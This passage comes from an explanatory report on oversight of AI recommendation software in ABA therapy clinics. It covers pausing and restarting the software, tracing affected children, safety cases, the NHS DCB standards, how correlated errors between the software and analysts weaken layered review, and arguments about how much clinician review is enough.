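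Pausing the software also stops its correct recommendations, which are the majority. While it is off, each child stays on the last step that an analyst approved, and analysts have to identify the children who need a change without its help. If planning a change from scratch takes 15 minutes, replacing all 905 accepted recommendations would take 226 hours a month, far more than the 132 hours set aside for review. The clinic would have to start with children who are hurting themselves, then turn to programmes that have stalled, and leave new choices of reward until later.

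Restarting should be harder than stopping. Under AIC-ABA's guidelines, if a concern remains unresolved, the analyst assesses the practicality, risk and impact of restarting. Requiring that assessment every time would be safer, because a vendor may wrongly believe it has fixed a fault. The software should first give correct recommendations for the cases it got wrong, then run silently, without its recommendations informing treatment. If the fault affected one recommendation in 20, a run of 60 comparable cases without it is reasonable evidence that it has been fixed, because an unfixed fault would be absent from all 60 only about 5% of the time. After that, analysts should review every recommendation of the affected type for a while. If the same fault returns, the clinic should permanently withdraw that type of recommendation.

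### Finding the children affected and telling their families

Suppose an update on 14 May makes the software treat every blank prompt field as "no help given", and the clinic notices on 9 June. By then, some children have moved on to steps they aren't ready for. To find them, the clinic needs a log that links each recommendation to the software version, the sessions it was based on, the analyst's decision and what the technicians then did. Without one, staff would have to reread every programme.

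The search should cover every recommendation since 14 May that relied on a session with blank prompts, including those that analysts approved without hesitation. It should start with skills that keep a child safe. A boy who seems to stop at the kerb by himself may have stopped because an adult touched his shoulder, so he should go back to practising with an adult beside him that same day. The check on the boy with the juice pictures can wait until later in the week. An analyst should decide each case herself, because automatically reversing a change to a self-injury plan could do more harm if the plan has since started to work. The clinic should also keep the affected decisions out of the vendor's training data.

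The clinic should tell families the same day if a child was injured or is still at risk, even if nobody yet knows the cause. It can tell other families within a few days. The child's analyst might tell the boy's mother: "For nearly four weeks, our software misread some of Sam's records, and we moved him on too early. He's back on one picture. He may have found some sessions frustrating, so please tell us if you noticed a change at home." She should also explain how to complain and what the clinic is doing to prevent a repeat.

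### Reporting beyond the clinic

CASP advises clinics to add AI errors to their existing incident-reporting system, with a quick route for urgent risks. It mentions one framework in which a panel judges each reported flaw. Its advice on error reporting covers the clinic and its vendor but no outside body. The same fault, however, may be affecting children at every other clinic that bought the software.

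If the recommender is a medical device, clinics can report problems with it through the FDA's device reporting system. Software exempt from device rules may fall outside that system, so other clinics might never hear of a fault. A clinic can reduce this risk with a contract that requires the vendor to warn all its customers within a set number of days of confirming a serious fault. The clinic should also find out in advance which injuries it must report to its state, its insurers or a licensing board, because these duties vary and staff won't have time to look them up on the day a child is hurt.

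## Working out whether the safeguards together are enough

To judge whether a clinic's limits, reviewers, right to pause and monthly audits together give enough protection, its managers have to estimate how many serious errors get past all of them and then decide whether that number is acceptable. Safety engineers set out this judgement in a *safety case*, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

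### Putting the argument in writing

A safety case consists of objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For the imaginary clinic, the objective might be that staff follow no more than one seriously wrong recommendation a month. The scope might be one version of the software, used to suggest teaching steps for children aged two to six, with an analyst approving each step. The argument would list the ways a child could be hurt and explain what prevents each one, and the evidence would come from the silent trial, the planted errors and the audits. If the clinic then takes on a ten-year-old, it has no argument that the software is safe for her, because she is outside the scope.

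Judging whether the safeguards are enough depends mostly on the list of hazards. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) began their assessment of the AI Clinician, software that recommends doses for sepsis, by defining four clinical hazards. An ABA clinic might start with the hazard of a boy practising stopping at the kerb before he is ready. This could happen if a technician touched his shoulder without recording it, the software counted the try as unaided, and the analyst didn't look at the prompt column. The clinic would need a safeguard at one or more of those points, and evidence that it works.

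*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* traces safety cases to the nuclear industry and contrasts them with compliance-based approaches, which presume a technology is safe if it meets set technical standards. An ABA clinic could obey every law and guideline that applies to it and still be unable to explain why the boy won't walk into traffic. Writing the explanation down also exposes assumptions, as the Health Foundation points out in a passage quoted in *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Everyone at the clinic may assume that analysts notice blank prompts, until somebody has to write that down and find evidence for it.

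### The NHS standards as a model

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has had standards of this kind for clinical software since 2009. DCB0129 applies to the maker of a system and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses it. Both the maker and the organisation must identify what could go wrong, judge how severe the harm would be, reduce the risk and summarise the safety argument in a safety case report. A clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, oversees this work.

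A maker can reuse its safety case for every customer, but each organisation must assess the risks in its own circumstances. In ABA, a vendor might show that its software handles complete session records correctly, but only the clinic knows how many of its records are incomplete. The maker must also give the customer its DCB0129 report. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* notes that under ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, makers need to disclose only the risks that remain after risk controls. The NHS standards don't bind an American ABA clinic, but the clinic can require the same report in its contract.

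The current versions, DCB0129 4.2 and DCB0160 3.2, date from 2018. NHS England accepts in its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* that they don't adequately address AI. A consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. For now, health and care bodies must "have regard to" the standards, a weaker duty than compliance. Parliament has since given the government power to make such standards compulsory for IT suppliers as well as care providers, and NHS England expects future versions to be issued under that power.

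Compliance with the clinical safety standards is poor. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. Among the tools with usable data, 17.3% had safety cases under both standards and 70.1% had no documented assurance. The survey covered all kinds of digital tools, not just AI, and a missing document doesn't prove that a tool is dangerous. But if a patient is hurt, a hospital without the documents will struggle to explain why it thought the tool was safe. No central body checks for the documents, so an organisation can go without them for years.

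A completed safety case can also mislead. *Safety cases for frontier AI* reports the criticism that safety cases give false assurance, because a sound one is very hard to write or review. *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2024) studied health care organisations that tried the method and found it promising but "fraught with challenge". Senior leaders had to choose between fixing risks that a safety case predicted and dealing with problems that had already harmed patients. For example, a clinic owner dealing with a child's injury may well put off fixing a form that has not yet hurt anyone.

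### From ten serious errors a month to 18 a year

The imaginary clinic's recommender makes 1,000 recommendations a month, of which 10 are wrong in a way that could cause serious harm. Suppose the limits built into the software hold back five of those, and reviewers catch 70% of the other five. Then

10 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.5

serious errors a month reach a child, or 18 a year. Some will do no damage, because a technician pauses the programme or the child is lucky.

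The result depends heavily on the 70% catch rate. If reviewers catch only 40%, 36 serious errors a year get through. A clinic could easily overestimate the rate even after measuring its reviewers carefully. Suppose it plants ten serious errors in an analyst's queue and she catches seven. If the software's limits would have stopped five of those seven anyway, only the other five planted errors would normally reach her, and she caught two of them, which is 40%. Limits tend to stop the blatant errors, such as a forbidden procedure or a huge cut in hours, and leave the analyst with the subtle ones. The clinic should therefore test her on errors that would get past its limits.

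The analyst cannot detect errors that come from a false record, such as one that omits a prompt the technician gave without noticing, because she reads the same record as the software. If half of the errors that pass the limits are of this kind, and she still catches 70% of the other half, her overall detection rate is 35%, and 39 serious errors a year reach children.

### Why success rates can't simply be multiplied

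The first calculation multiplied the safeguards' failure rates. That is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that an error which gets past one safeguard is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, explain what happens when they aren't. They studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms for a human reader. If the two examine the images separately, the chance that both miss a cancer is

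P(both miss) = P(software misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance.

The covariance is positive when the same cancers are hard for both the software and the reader, and the pair then misses more cancers than you would expect from multiplying their separate miss rates. It is negative when each tends to find what the other misses.

The same formula shows what a second analyst would add at the clinic. Each analyst misses all the errors that come from false records and 30% of the rest, or 65% on average. Multiplying gives a 42% chance that both miss an error. But the two analysts are blind to the same half, which makes the covariance 0.12, and the true chance is about 54%. A check on the data does more good, even if it is far from perfect:

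| Safeguards | Serious errors reaching children each month | Each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 120 |
| Limits only | 5 | 60 |
| Limits, and review that catches 70% | 1.5 | 18 |
| Limits, and review that catches 40% | 3 | 36 |
| Limits, and review that catches 70%, but half the errors come from false records | 3.25 | 39 |
| The same, with a second analyst reading the same records | 2.7 | 33 |
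| The same, with one analyst and a video check that corrects half of the false records | 2 | 24 |

The last two rows help show how much protection is enough. A safety case usually has to show that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", a test that Liberati and colleagues take from industries such as transport and mining. If the video check takes 20 hours a month, it prevents one serious error for every 16 hours of work. A clinic that had the time for this check but left it out would fail the test, at 39 errors a year. With the check, at 24 errors a year, it might pass if every further improvement needed far more resources to prevent far fewer errors.

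Shared failures are common even when people try to avoid them. In 1986, Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of one program through a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026, *Complementary Vulnerabilities*). Eckhardt and Lee had explained a year earlier that this should be expected because some inputs are hard for every version.

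ABA recommenders may be especially prone to this because developers train and test them on how well they reproduce clinicians' plans. A model that has learned clinicians' habits will miss some of the same things they do. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) gives an example in which the aid is right every time its user would have been right alone. That overlap lowers the accuracy of the pair from 68% to 67%. The loss is tiny, but it suggests that a recommender that agrees with clinicians slightly less often could be more useful if it detected things they overlook.

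### Measuring the errors that clinicians and software share

Amoei and colleagues propose that each site measure the overlap on its own cases before it adopts a model. Clinicians record their decisions without seeing the model's output, the model receives the same information, and evaluators score both against a standard chosen in advance. In their invented example, 1,000 cases turn out like this:

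| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinician is wrong in 95 cases and the model in 75. Both are wrong in 15, roughly twice the seven or so expected if their errors were independent. The model could still help with the 80 cases that only the clinician got wrong, but it might lead her to abandon a correct answer in the 60 that only the model got wrong.

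A clinic that has run a silent trial already has most of what it needs for this table. Scoring is harder because the raters have to watch session video. If they judge from the technician's records, they will miss the same false entries that the analyst and the software missed, and will mark both as correct when both were wrong.

Sample size is another obstacle. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number that independence predicts. They calculate that a pair whose errors were independent would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. An ABA clinic can't rate 20,000 cases, so it would do better to read the shared errors it finds and look for a common cause. The proposal is also untested. They know of no site that has published such a table for its own clinicians and a language model.

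Errors that start out independent can become shared once the software and the clinician influence each other. The same paper reports an analysis of 58 cases from the diagnostic trial by Everett and colleagues. When the AI system gave its opinion after the clinician, it included all of the clinician's listed diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it went first. An ABA clinic that asks its analysts to write down a judgement first should therefore keep the note away from the model until the model has produced its suggestion, because otherwise the model may simply repeat the analyst's judgement.

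### What rejections cost

Review also causes harm, which a count of serious errors leaves out. If analysts refuse 5% of the 940 correct recommendations, children lose 47 useful changes a month, or 564 a year. Most of these would have saved a few weeks of dull or wasted teaching. But if one in 50 would have replaced a failing plan for self-injury, a child is left on such a plan about 11 times a year.

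Stricter review can make this worse. Suppose analysts become more suspicious and catch 80% of the serious errors that pass the limits, up from 70%, but now refuse 15% of the right recommendations. They prevent one more serious error every two months but refuse 94 more right recommendations every month, or 188 for each extra error prevented. That may be worthwhile for self-injury plans, but it almost certainly isn't for choices of reward.

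### Comparing the result with care without the software

Whether 39 serious errors a year are a good reason to switch the software off depends on how many there would be without it. If analysts planned the same 1,000 changes a month themselves and 0.5% were seriously wrong, 60 serious errors a year would reach children, and the software would be an improvement. At a rate of 0.2%, there would be only 24, and the software would be making care more dangerous.

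Some of the 39 cases would also have happened without the software. Thirty of them come from false records, which an analyst working alone might have believed too. Because the same false records can mislead both her and the software, she is a weaker check on it, but removing it would prevent less harm than the count of 39 suggests.

Under the earlier assumptions, the software also saves about 77 hours a month, because planning the 905 accepted changes from scratch would take 226 hours, while review takes 132 and the audit 17. If each child needs eight hours of an analyst's time a month, the clinic could take nine more children off its waiting list. Without the software, those children would go months without any therapy at an age when early teaching matters. The benefit disappears if the owner uses the saved hours to employ fewer analysts. The children who benefit are also different from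 those who bear the risk, which is hard to justify if most of the 39 errors affect children who don't speak.

ABA clinics rarely measure how often their analysts make mistakes when working without software. Outside a few experiments, nobody asks a panel of experts to grade a sample of ordinary programme changes. Two good analysts can make different choices for the same child, so graders need a way to tell an error from a preference. A single-case graph shows whether a child improved, but not whether another programme would have helped more. Clinics also have little reason to collect error rates, since insurers pay for hours of service and publishing an error rate would mostly attract complaints.

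Amoei and colleagues cite an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 795,000 Americans a year, which gives general medicine a rough baseline. That figure doesn't carry over to ABA, which involves different decisions and harms. A clinic can get its own baseline from its silent trial by having the panel judge the analysts' decisions alongside the software's, without knowing which is which. It has to do this before the software goes live, because once analysts have worked with the software for a year, their decisions no longer show what they would have decided without it.

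### The case for relying on the clinician

American law comes closest to treating a clinician's review as a sufficient safeguard. The federal exemption for decision support software and Illinois's therapy law both rely on a professional to check the software's output, and neither requires the software to meet a minimum accuracy. The two sets of ABA guidelines also make the analyst responsible for what she uses, but both call for regular evaluation of the software as well.

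The best argument for this view is that she can find out things that aren't in the data. She can ask the boy's mother about his ear, watch him in the session and notice that he only works for Dana. She has also always had to weigh fallible advice from colleagues, supervisors and textbooks, and nobody requires supervisors to be tested in a trial. There is some evidence that people and models make different mistakes. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which physicians' errors differed from the models' errors more than the models' errors differed from each other. A human reviewer may therefore be a better check on a model than a second model.

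Unlike a colleague, an AI system may offer 50 suggestions a day. In the experiments with planted errors, wrong advice made clinicians' decisions worse even when they had training and plenty of time. Holding the analyst responsible may make her more careful, but it can't help her see an error in a record that looks normal. The argument is convincing for an analyst who has time to visit the child and uses it, but the laws don't require her to have that time.

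### The case for demanding evidence first

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that human oversight is too weak to rely on. He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. He also argues that the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm and then blame the person who was supposed to catch its mistakes. Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works before the public approves or rejects the plan.

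Applied to ABA, this would require the clinic and its vendor to show that analysts catch the software's errors. A demanding reader would also ask whether children do better. Amoei and colleagues share part of Green's worry, noting that guidance on clinical AI rarely specifies how to tell whether human oversight is working. But they want to measure and strengthen review rather than give up on it.

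A demand for outcome evidence can be impossible to meet if the outcome is rare. To detect a fall in serious errors from 3 to 1.5 per 1,000 programme changes, a trial would need about 16,000 changes in each group. That is more than two and a half years of the imaginary clinic's recommendations, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then. Children on the waiting list would go without treatment in the meantime. Ordinary ABA practice has never had to pass such a test.

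This objection is much stronger against a trial that measures rare injuries than against one that measures progress. The English depression trial needed only 951 patients because it measured improvement, which is common. A few ABA providers could together run a similar trial that measures the skills children learn and also records distress and injuries. Measuring how many planted errors analysts catch costs even less, so a clinic has little excuse not to do it.

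### The case for less review of a well-tested system

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has prescription pilots in which physicians check the system less as it proves reliable. Automated insulin pumps operate with even less oversight, since no clinician reviews each dose.

Supporters of this approach can point out that review takes time from other work and sometimes makes decisions worse. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2026 meta-analysis in which teams of clinicians and language models did not reliably outperform whichever of the two did better alone. The imaginary clinic spends 16 hours a month reviewing teaching steps with complete records. If the software is nearly always right about those steps and an error delays a child by a week, the analysts could do more good by using that time to watch sessions with children who hurt themselves.

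A good test result applies only to the version, clients and conditions tested. Utah's published results all date from the period of full review, so they can't show what happens when it ends. Reducing review also removes information, because analysts' rejections are often the first sign that something has changed. Without them, an ABA clinic might need months to discover that a teaching step came too early. A clinic that reduces review therefore has to keep checking a random sample of the cases that would otherwise go unreviewed, and be ready to restore full review within a day. With those measures in place, the case for reducing review already holds for switches between approved rewards. It could extend to routine teaching steps at a clinic that checks its session records against video, but not to a plan for a child who bangs his head.
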